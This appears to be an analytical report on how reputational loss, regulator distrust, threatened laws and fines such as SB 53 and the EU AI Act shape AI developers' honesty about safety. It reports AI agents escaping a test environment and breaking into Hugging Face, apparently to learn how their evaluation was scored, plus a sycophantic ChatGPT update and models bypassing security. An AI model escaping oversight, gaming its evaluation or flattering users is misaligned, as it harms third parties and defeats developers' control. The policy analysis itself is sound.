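Public embarrassment can make a company withdraw a product. *RealHarm* (2025), a review of publicly reported failures of chatbots and similar systems, found that almost 90% damaged the reputation of the organisation using the system. In about a fifth of those cases the consequences were severe, and the organisation often took the system offline. The first figure is unsurprising because the sample excludes failures that never became public, which could not have damaged anyone's reputation. Many of the severe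 cases involved chatbots that said something absurd or offensive to customers, who could tell that something was wrong without an investigation.

The review's most expensive example is a factual error in a 2023 advertisement for Google's Bard chatbot, which contributed to a $100 billion fall in the market value of Google's parent company. Investors were probably worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft, which had just shown off an AI search engine. They had little reason to think Google was hiding a danger.

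Evidence about more serious failures at the leading developers is harder to interpret:

| Public failure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024: the two leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling future AI resign, and one accuses the company of neglecting safety | Investors value OpenAI at over $80 billion | $157 billion in October 2024 |
| April 2025: an update makes ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas | OpenAI's annual revenue is running at about $5.5 billion in December 2024 | About $10 billion in June 2025 |
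| July 2026: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | ChatGPT has over 800 million weekly users in October 2025 | OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 |

Every figure rose, but demand for AI was growing so fast that almost any comparison would have shown a rise. Growing from 800 million users to 1.2 billion in a year takes about 3.4% growth a month. At that pace, a company that lost 5% of its users would make up the loss in about six weeks. The reported number therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would have had 1.2 billion users or 1.3 billion without the break-in.

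Before-and-after comparisons can also overstate the damage from a failure. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's market share had dropped below 50% by June 2026, a month before the break-in, because more people were choosing Google's Gemini. Anyone who compared ChatGPT's share at the start and end of the year could easily blame the break-in for a decline that had begun earlier.

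Comparing a company with its rivals has problems too. If users leave OpenAI for Google, the difference in their user numbers changes by twice the number who switched. If the scandal makes people distrust all chatbots, both companies lose users and the difference may not change. Researchers could learn more from business contracts that came up for renewal just before and just after the news, especially if they knew which customers had heard it.

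Users also learned the worst news about OpenAI's own conduct gradually. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) says that the company published a report in late August acknowledging that it had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and had let the evaluation continue. A month later, OpenAI disclosed that it had notified "dozens of third parties" about other cases in which its models might have bypassed security or disrupted a service. *OpenAI’s security fiasco explodes* (Marcus, 2026) criticised the company for disclosing this so slowly. OpenAI announced its 1.2 billion users only four days after the second disclosure, when few people could have reacted to it yet.

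### Investors, large customers and staff

Nobody could run an ordinary event study on OpenAI's break-in, because the company had no publicly traded shares in July. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, after an initial public offering that raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). They rose 17% on the first day, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Anthropic had already disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, so the incidents did not put investors off altogether, but the shares might have sold for more had the incidents not happened.

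Economists can now measure how Anthropic's shares react to bad news, but they will still have to separate lost trust from other costs. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists several ways an AI failure could reach investors, including lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs and "damage to enterprise trust". Only the last is clearly a reputational penalty. The article also notes that safety is central to Anthropic's brand. A company with such a brand has more to lose from a scandal, which gives it a stronger reason both to be careful and to hide a bad result.

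Large customers don't always want more caution. Fortune (2026) reports that the US defence department clashed with Anthropic over military uses of its Claude models, and that by June 2026 the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off them. Anthropic lost this business because of that disagreement, not because of a safety failure. The same department had awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, days after Grok publicly praised Hitler. Officials had probably negotiated most of that contract beforehand, but the scandal did not stop them from announcing it.

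Employees have had the clearest effect. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Within about a week, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and the company began releasing former employees from the agreements. A misleading safety case will rarely meet all three conditions present in this case: the deal was unfair to people whose work OpenAI needed, the evidence was a document anyone could understand, and the company could fix the problem easily.

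Resignations over danger to the public have had less obvious results. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that a researcher left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that leading developers were "gambling with our lives". He had joined earlier that year because of the company's reputation for safety, according to the commentary site The State of AI, and he still considered its safety work sincere but hard to protect from competition. Two months after he left, Anthropic completed its record share sale. Staff discontent may have contributed to its decision in November to delay training its next model, but no public evidence separates that motive from the others.

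Resignations can also backfire. If the most worried employees leave, less worried colleagues will write the next safety case, and fewer people inside will be inclined to challenge it. Those who leave can speak more freely but soon lose track of what the company knows. It is also unclear how many outsiders would follow them by turning down a job or cancelling a subscription. Delaney and colleagues cite surveys in which most people say they are concerned about AI, but those surveys don't measure how many would act on that concern in these ways.

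### The trust of regulators

Unlike the other groups, regulators cannot stop dealing with a company that has misled them. When they review its later submissions, they can ask for the raw results, repeat more of the tests and stop giving it the benefit of the doubt.

The earlier example of a developer that reports only its best test shows how a loss of trust could prevent approval. Suppose a regulator will approve a system only if the chance that it is unsafe is below 5%. The regulator thinks a developer with a clean record is 90% likely to have run one test and 10% likely to have run five and reported only a pass. After a reported pass, it should put the chance that the system is unsafe at about 3.3% and approve it. If it has caught the developer hiding results before, it might reverse those odds, to 10% for one test and 90% for five. After the same reported pass, it should then put the chance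 that the system is unsafe at about 8.7%, which is too high for approval.

The distrusted developer could still win approval. If the regulator ran one new, independent test and the system passed, the chance would drop to about 1%. The test would delay the developer, perhaps by a few weeks. In a market where competitors release new models every month or two, that delay could easily cost more than a modest fine, and it would recur with every model until the developer regained the regulator's trust.

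Regulators in other industries have imposed this kind of burden. In November 2019, after the two 737 MAX crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft and had its own inspectors do the work. It returned part of that work to Boeing only in September 2025.

After the Volkswagen scandal, the US Environmental Protection Agency became suspicious of the whole industry and told carmakers it would add tests under conditions they could not predict. In January 2017, based partly on these tests, it accused Fiat Chrysler of using undisclosed software in about 104,000 diesel vehicles. Honest manufacturers had to undergo the new tests too, but they benefited because the agency was more likely to catch cheating rivals.

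Closer scrutiny can discourage candour if regulators apply it carelessly. A developer that reports its own mistake and then faces a year of extra inspections will hesitate to report the next one. Regulators can reduce this problem by treating mistakes that a company reports more leniently than mistakes they discover themselves. They also need enough skilled staff to carry out the extra checks, because otherwise a company has little to fear from losing their trust.

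Loss of trust is a weaker sanction in AI than in aviation, because a distrusted developer can still launch its model while the EU's AI Office or California's attorney general looks into its claims.

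## The threat of stricter regulation

A developer might behave well so that legislators see no need for stricter laws, such as a requirement to get approval before each release. This threat can influence companies before any law exists, and it seems to have influenced some polluters. It is weaker for AI developers because each one bears only part of the political consequences of its own bad behaviour, and because defeating a bill can be cheaper than behaving well enough to make it unnecessary.

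### What good behaviour is worth

The economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli provided the standard model in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). A regulator offers a polluter a voluntary agreement to cut its emissions. If the company refuses, legislators may pass a law that forces it to make cuts. The company accepts the agreement if

cost of voluntary measures ≤ probability of the law × cost of the law.

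Suppose a safety law would cost an AI developer $500 million and has a 30% chance of passing. Good behaviour that removed that chance would be worth up to $150 million to the company. The company would agree to outside testing that cost $100 million, but not to testing that cost $200 million. If the law had only a 10% chance of passing, good behaviour would be worth at most $50 million, and the company would refuse both. Segerson and Miceli (1997) concluded in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* that a greater chance of legislation generally leads to larger voluntary cuts in pollution.

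A company's incentive to impress legislators depends on how much its behaviour changes the chance of a law. If legislators are 90% likely to act whatever the company does, it gains nothing by impressing them. It may still prepare early, since rushing to comply later could cost more.

The model also assumes that the regulator can see what the company does. Legislators often can't, and the threat of a stricter law can then give companies a reason to hide problems. Suppose that disclosing a bad test result would raise the chance of the $500 million law by five percentage points, an expected cost to the developer of $25 million. If the developer hides the result and someone exposes it, the chance rises by 20 points, an expected cost of $100 million. Hiding the result is therefore cheaper if the chance of exposure is below 25%. A regulatory threat supports the duty to disclose only if outsiders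 have a good chance of finding what a company leaves out.

### The free-rider problem

A law usually binds a whole industry, so one company's restraint mostly benefits the others. If a developer can lower the chance of the law that would cost it $500 million by only five percentage points, behaving well saves it an expected $25 million. If six such developers would each have to spend $60 million to behave well, each would lose $35 million by doing so alone. If all six did it, the 30% chance would disappear, and each would have spent $60 million to avoid an expected cost of $150 million. But each would do better by letting the other five pay, which economists call free-riding.

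A voluntary scheme can survive free-riding. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example with two identical companies that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants total emissions of 16 and will tax both companies if they miss the target. If only one company takes part, it has to make the whole 4-unit cut itself.

| What a company does | Its profit if the other takes part | Its profit if the other does not |
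|---|---|---|
| Takes part | $96 | $84 |
| Does not take part | $100 | $64, after the tax |

A company earns more by free-riding if the other company takes part. If the other refuses, it earns $84 by making the whole cut itself and $64 by refusing too. One company therefore makes the whole cut, and the industry meets its target. But under a stricter target of 12 units, a company that makes the whole cut earns $36, the same as it would earn under the tax, so both companies might refuse.

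This reassuring result depends on one company being able to make up for another. A factory can cut its emissions by four units to offset a neighbour that cuts nothing, but a careful AI developer can't offset a careless one, because testing its own model twice as thoroughly does not make its rival's model any safer. If the rival causes an accident, legislators may pass the law anyway. The companies in Dawson and Segerson's example also know the target and know that the regulator will carry out the threat, whereas no legislature has told AI developers how much good behaviour would be enough.

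### Evidence from American pollution programmes

In its voluntary 33/50 programme, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. It invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 joined. Nobody could enforce their pledges. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) reports that participants' releases fell by 59% between 1990 and 1996, while non-participants' releases fell by 43%.

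Economists disagree about how much of this the programme caused. In *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, Khanna and Damon (1999) found that it significantly reduced releases from chemical companies, but a later study of more industries found no effect after allowing for the general downward trend. In *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Bi and Khanna (2012) examined individual plants and found that participating plants cut their releases faster. Earlier researchers had counted every plant of a participating company as a participant, although most of those plants had never joined.

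The cuts made by companies outside the programme are just as relevant to whether threats work. Bi and Khanna (2008) point out in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* that a 1990 law had put the 17 chemicals on a list of air pollutants that would later face compulsory limits. An international treaty was also phasing out two of them. Companies that never joined may have been preparing for limits they expected anyway, rather than behaving well to prevent a law.

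There is better evidence that threatened companies were more willing to join. Innes and Sam studied 325 manufacturers and found that those that had faced an EPA or state enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 were about 12 percentage points more likely to take part. Khanna and Damon likewise found that chemical companies had a strong incentive to join because they might avoid legal liability and the cost of compulsory rules. The EPA had said that participants would get no special treatment, according to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, but Innes and Sam found that regulators scrutinised them less after they joined. Companies were apparently responding to a threat against them individually, so free-riding was less of a problem.

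Innes and Sam also found that companies operating in states with more members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, were more likely to join. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, found lower toxic releases in states with more members of conservation groups. They treat membership as a measure of the threat of stricter regulation, since a large group can more easily campaign for a new law. The measure is imperfect because residents of such states may also complain more to companies or elect officials who enforce existing laws more strictly.

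Metal-finishing companies faced a more specific threat. The EPA proposed limits on their waste water in 1995 and stricter ones in 2001, and ran a voluntary programme in between. *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2009) compared 65 plants that joined the programme with 134 that did not. Over the whole period, joining made little or no difference to air emissions. The threat of regulation was associated with large cuts at both groups of plants, and participants did better than the others only in the later years, when the threat had grown.

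The result is less solid than it sounds. Brouhle and colleagues measured the threat to each plant by the share of its emissions that came from chemicals the rule would cover, and found that plants whose share fell had also cut their total emissions. But cutting emissions of a covered chemical lowers both the share and the total, so part of the correlation is arithmetic. The EPA exempted the industry in 2003, after its analysis showed that the rule would close half of the independent metal-finishing shops, so if the threat worked, it did so without becoming law. The exemption also showed companies that regulators may back down from a rule that would ruin them.

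These studies suggest that threats can probably change what companies do, especially when officials are already focused on a particular company. They provide less evidence about honesty, because plants had to report their toxic releases every year, in the same records that revealed the poor results of Responsible Care. An AI developer could respond to a similar threat by improving its published documents without changing its testing.

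### Persuasion backed by harsher steps

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, proposes an "enforcement pyramid" that lets a regulator threaten companies one at a time. The regulator starts at the wide base, with persuasion, and moves up to harsher penalties only if the company refuses to cooperate. If the company starts to comply, the regulator moves back down. Most cases should end near the base, because companies know they will face harsher penalties if they don't cooperate.

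| Step in the pyramid | Could California take it against an AI developer? |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | Yes |
| Warning letter | Yes |
| Civil penalty | Yes, under SB 53 |
| Criminal prosecution | Not under SB 53 |
| Temporary suspension | No, but the state's advisers proposed an emergency shutdown power in November 2026 |
| Loss of licence | No, because developers do not need a licence |

Ayres and Braithwaite think that a regulator with only one drastic sanction is in a weak position. An agency that can take a television station off the air, but can do nothing milder, will hardly ever use its power, and stations know this. California has the opposite problem, since its harshest sanction is a civil penalty. If it added only a shutdown power, a developer could reasonably bet that officials would never close a product used by millions of people over a misleading safety document. Intermediate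 sanctions, such as compulsory outside testing for that developer or a ban on releasing its next model until it corrects the document, would make the threat more believable.

The pyramid suits companies with mixed motives. Braithwaite spent years interviewing executives and watching inspections in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. He met managers who paid for expensive improvements despite almost no risk of punishment, because they thought it was right or because it was the law. Constant punishment alienates these managers. He also met managers who would exploit a lenient inspector, and persuasion alone fails with them. His research doesn't show how common each group is, but a regulator who starts gently and escalates doesn't need to know in advance.

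Friendly inspectors also learned more. Nursing directors and mine safety managers would take an inspector aside and point out a fault that head office had refused to pay to fix. They wanted the inspector to demand the fix, which helped only if the inspector had the power to enforce it. A safety tester at an AI company whose managers have dropped her unfavorable results might use a regulator in the same way.

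This approach works best when the regulator and the company deal with each other repeatedly. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a regulator would have many chances to escalate. But the approach gives a company the benefit of the doubt at first, and with a sufficiently dangerous model the first violation could be catastrophic. A regulator could start higher up the pyramid for such models and reserve persuasion for late paperwork and minor omissions.

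Ayres and Braithwaite apply the same idea to whole industries. A government first lets companies regulate themselves. If that fails, it makes them write rules that officials can enforce, and if that fails too, it imposes its own rules. California moved AI developers to the second stage with SB 53, which makes them follow the frameworks they write. Whether developers behave well enough to stay at that stage depends on how seriously they take the threat of government-written rules.

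### How credible the threat to AI companies has been

California nearly passed a tougher law first. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut the models down, and hire an independent auditor every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) calls this an unusual move on a state bill.

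The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. According to Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, lobbying by the technology industry made even this bill weaker than the version Wiener had introduced. Companies had good reason to conclude that a threatened law might never take effect, or might be much weaker by the time it did.

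Politicians in Washington tried to weaken the threat further. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's spending package, as Government Technology reported. The House approved a ten-year moratorium, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect on schedule. But a company deciding how much to spend on good behaviour has to consider both the chance that a law passes and the chance that it survives. If a law has a 30% chance of passing and a 60% chance of surviving, the chance of a lasting law is 18%, which lowers the value of avoiding it from $150 million to $90 million.

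The federal government can also act without Congress, as it did in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Companies might fear such orders, but without a published standard, they cannot tell from an order what conduct would have prevented it.

The threat from California grew in 2026, after AI agents began breaking out of test environments. Pho reports that the state did not consider OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face serious enough to require reporting under SB 53, and that Wiener thought Newsom should have accepted his original bill, SB 1047. Wiener has an obvious interest in that conclusion. SB 1047 might not have prevented the break-in, but it would have given the state more to investigate, including an auditor's report.

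In November, Newsom released recommendations that went well beyond SB 53 and revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. The office of the Governor of California lists the main ones:

- the state, not the companies, would set baseline standards for all AI developers;
- outsiders would have to test models during training, development and deployment;
- companies would need verified plans for shutting their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
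- the state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

In CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the baseline standards could matter more for good faith than the shutdown power in the headline, because developers could no longer rely on their own lax thresholds.

These are only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). California has more power over the industry than most states, since many of the largest AI companies are there. The office of the Governor of California (2025) counted 32 of the world's top 50. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) has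 also reviewed a proposed ballot measure that would create a commission to regulate frontier AI companies. Voters can pass such a measure even if the legislature is unwilling, although companies can pay for a campaign against it.

The threat is therefore more credible than it was in 2024, but it may have come too late to encourage restraint. Newsom's office cites dozens of incidents as the reason for the proposals, so bad conduct seems to make a law more likely. Yet the proposed standards would apply to every developer, including those with clean records. A company that expects a law in 2027 whatever it does has reason to prepare for it and lobby over the details, but little reason to sacrifice more to prevent it. Legislators could restore the incentive for restraint by making the burden depend on conduct, for example by inspecting a developer less often if its last three safety documents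 passed outside review.

Britain has made a softer threat. In its 2024 manifesto, the governing Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but it has not yet passed any. In November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, published by Business Quarter in December, reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill.

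There is a case for seeking an international agreement before passing a British law. If several large markets adopted the same rules, a developer could not escape them by launching elsewhere first, and each government would worry less about driving companies away. But international agreements are slow and often vague. Until one exists, a developer can treat a British law as distant, and ministers can cite the promised treaty as a respectable reason to keep postponing the bill.

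### Lobbying instead of behaving well

Segerson and Miceli assume that a company can change the chance of a law passing only by reaching an agreement. In practice, the company can also spend money on lobbying to change it. In the earlier example, a law that would cost the company $500 million has a 30% chance of passing. If $80 million of safety work would lower that chance to 10%, it would reduce the company's expected costs by $100 million, so the work is worth doing. But if a $20 million lobbying campaign would also lower the chance to 10%, the company will prefer to lobby. The remaining threat then has an expected cost of only $50 million, which is less than the cost of the safety work.

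*Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant 2003) models an environmental lobby and a polluters' lobby competing to influence legislators. It finds that the two sides still reach voluntary agreements that leave society better off than legislation would. *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, also by Glachant, studies promises that nobody can enforce, like most of those AI developers made before 2026. Such promises can work better than legislation when lobbying is very effective, provided that neither the company nor the regulator heavily discounts the future. One reason is that effective lobbying also weakens any law that would be passed instead.

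The threat of stricter regulation works only if companies give enough weight to the future, and that condition is hard to meet in AI. A developer that thinks the next year will decide who leads the industry will not give up much now to avoid a law that might pass in three years. A voluntary promise from such a company is less credible than one from a chemical manufacturer that expects to run the same plant for decades.

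AI companies and their investors have spent heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Legislators elsewhere could see that sponsoring a similar bill might draw well-funded opposition to their own campaigns. In 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

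A company can lobby against a bill in good faith because it thinks the bill is badly written, and legislators need to hear from people who understand the technology. Lobbying becomes a problem for safety cases when a company tells legislators that its voluntary safeguards make a law unnecessary and then weakens those safeguards once the bill has failed. The threat of regulation can prevent this only if legislators are willing to bring the bill back.

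### Companies that ask for regulation

The threat of stricter law may still work on developers who say they want it, because their position can change. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. OpenAI later asked the White House to shield companies from state AI laws, and two years after his first testimony Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". He may have changed his mind for good reasons, but legislators who had relied on his first answer would have misjudged what the company would accept.

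Self-interest can also lead a company to support a law sincerely. Innes and Sam note that a company may want tighter standards because they raise its rivals' costs. Suppose a law costs a careful developer only $50 million, because it already does most of what the law requires, but costs each rival $500 million. If the careful developer then gains $80 million in profit from customers its rivals lose, it ends up $30 million ahead. A more public-spirited company might want the same law because it wants to be more cautious but cannot afford to do so alone.

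In either case, the threat doesn't put pressure on the company that asks for the law, but it still puts pressure on the others. That pressure may even be stronger, because an industry that disagrees in public will find it harder to persuade legislators that a bill is unworkable. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before the legislature passed it, which made it harder for other developers to claim that no leading company could accept the bill.

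An endorsement is better evidence of a company's good faith if the law would require something new of the company. Anthropic had been publishing a safety framework for two years when it endorsed SB 53, so the law's main duty added little to what it already did. Standards written by the state, and a power to shut down models, would demand far more of any developer. If Becerra keeps his promise, companies that have asked for regulation will have to take a position on both early in 2027.

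## Fines, lawsuits and orders to withdraw a model

Once a law is in force, a company can weigh the cost of breaking it against the gain. In the standard economic account, which Gary Becker set out in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), a penalty deters a company if

chance of punishment × size of penalty > gain from the breach.

The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. Suppose a developer would gain $10 million by leaving a bad test result out of its safety report, and has a 20% chance of paying a penalty for it. The penalty has to exceed $50 million for the developer to lose money on average.

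Braithwaite found in his interviews that some managers obey the law without making this calculation. But even a well-meaning company can rationalize a small omission when a launch date is close, and the prospect of a large fine gives its lawyers a reason to object.

### The maximum fines

| Law | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
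| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Same as New York | January 2027, or January 2028 for breaches of the framework and audit duties |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2026 |

Earlier versions of the California and New York laws set larger fines. A California Legislature analysis shows that amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. New York's original act allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) gives the current, lower limits. Illinois can also fine a developer that fails to get its yearly audit, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois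 Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, tied its largest fines to the cost of the computing used to train a model. The limits were 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train, a first fine could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the limit in SB 53.

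The European Commission gained its powers to investigate and fine developers on 2 August 2026, as scheduled (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, it can fine a developer for a negligent breach as well as a deliberate one, so a company can be fined over a careless safety report even if it sincerely believed the report.

### What the fines would cost a large developer

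Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's report on its November securities filing. At that rate, the company would take in $1 million in about eight minutes and $68 billion in a year. Three percent of that annual revenue is about $2 billion.

To compare these fines with the gain from an early release, suppose a new model raises Anthropic's sales by 5% and half of the extra revenue is profit. Releasing the model a week early would then be worth about $32 million. Suppose also that a company that breaks a rule to release early has a 20% chance of being punished.

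| | One SB 53 violation | EU fine at the current revenue rate | EU fine at the revenue rate a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million | About $2 billion | About $170 million |
| Expected penalty | $200,000 | About $400 million | About $34 million |
| Chance of punishment needed to outweigh $32 million | Even certainty is not enough | 1.6% | 19% |

The last column matters because the EU caps fines based on revenue in the previous financial year, and Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was only $1.4 billion. A fast-growing company's maximum fine can therefore be based on much less revenue than it earns when it breaks the rule. With these numbers, the EU fine would still be just large enough to deter the early release.

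Hiding a bad result may also save a developer much more than a week. If reporting it honestly would delay the model by three months, hiding it would be worth about $420 million, slightly more than the expected EU fine at Anthropic's current revenue. These fines are the maximum, and a regulator that wants to look reasonable will rarely start there. For example, Boeing's penalty for misleading the FAA at first only equalled its gain.

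### Counting the violations

SB 53's $1 million limit applies to each violation, so total fines can be higher. Forlini reports that The Midas Project alleges at least three violations by OpenAI. Three violations would carry a maximum fine of $3 million under SB 53 and $7 million under New York's scale. If the chance of punishment were 20%, California would need to count 160 violations, each fined at the maximum, for the expected fines to match a gain of $32 million.

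SB 53 doesn't define how to count violations. If a developer publishes a safety report with four false statements, the state might argue for four violations and the developer for one. If a company runs a model for 100 days without a safeguard its framework requires, the state might try to count each day, although the act does not mention daily fines. No court has ruled on either point. Only a count very favorable to the state would produce a fine that a company of Anthropic's size would notice.

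Ordinary consumer law can produce much larger totals. California's Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and a company that misleads the public may commit thousands of violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had imposed only $1,250 per violation but counted each misleading communication separately, and the appeals court left more than 240,000 violations in place.

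If a court counted 100,000 violations by an AI developer, the maximum penalty would be $250 million. With a 20% chance of punishment, the expected penalty would be $50 million, more than the assumed gain from a week's head start. An old law against misleading customers might therefore deter a developer better than the new law about AI. The old law is less useful against a misleading document that only a regulator sees, such as the confidential summaries of internal risks that developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services. A state would also struggle to count thousands of violations in a single technical report that few people read.

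### The chance of punishment

Under each of the three state laws, only the state's attorney general can sue, so the chance of punishment depends heavily on the priorities of three offices. If each had an independent 20% chance of punishing the same false statement, there would be about a 49% chance that at least one did. The expected penalty across the three states would still be only $600,000 if it were a first violation in each.

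SB 53 makes some evidence easier to find. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer that blacks out part of a required document must describe and justify the redaction, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator who suspects that a company used commercial secrecy to hide a bad result can therefore ask for the original, although this only helps if someone wrote the result down.

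The EU has much stronger legal powers but may lack the people to use them. The Commission can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and order a developer to reduce a risk. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*, the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine a company just for refusing a request for information. But Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for enforcement and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

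Large fines also make concealment more valuable. If a company can cut its chance of punishment from 20% to 10% by keeping bad results out of its records, it saves an expected $100,000 when the fine is $1 million. When the fine is $2 billion, the expected saving is $200 million, and the company could afford to spend a lot on lawyers to limit what staff write down. Raising fines without improving detection could therefore make the evidence worse. A separate penalty for withholding information, like the EU's, reduces that problem if officials know what to request.

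### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first serious test of the American laws came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

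The state concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in under SB 53, according to Pho. No deaths, injuries or damage near $1 billion are known, which rules out every type of critical safety incident except a model deceiving its developer to get round controls. That type excludes tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, and a lawyer could argue that the exclusion does not cover a hacking test because it is not designed to make a model deceive its developer. The state would still have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that this revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

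The amendments that cut the fine had also narrowed some types of incident to those that cause actual harm. The category for loss of control of a model would probably have covered the break-in if it had not required death or injury. SB 53's safety reports would not have helped much either, because developers have to publish them when they release a model, and these models were still in testing.

SB 53 was still relevant to OpenAI's conduct, because it requires frameworks to cover internal use too. But the state could not rely on the break-in itself and would need to find that OpenAI had broken its own rules or made a misleading statement about them.

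### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and filed a civil suit against OpenAI on 16 November (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous, and had done so in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

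The state's allegation that matters most for good faith is that OpenAI assured the public it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it deliberately removed or left out safeguards that it used in its released models. In the weeks before the break-in, OpenAI allegedly "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it.

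A company that ignored a warning failed in its duty to act, whereas one that missed it may have been honest but badly organised. The state doesn't necessarily have to prove which happened. To show a fraudulent practice under the Unfair Competition Law, it must prove that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, so OpenAI could lose even if it believed its assurances. SB 53, by contrast, excuses a false statement if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith.

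The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without details, since a loss of control could mean anything from an agent visiting a forbidden website to another break-in.

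OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports, and would keep working with the attorney general. The reply has some basis, since Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents with its own models. But the claim that OpenAI described its controls misleadingly could be true even if other labs have the same technical problem, and no court has decided it.

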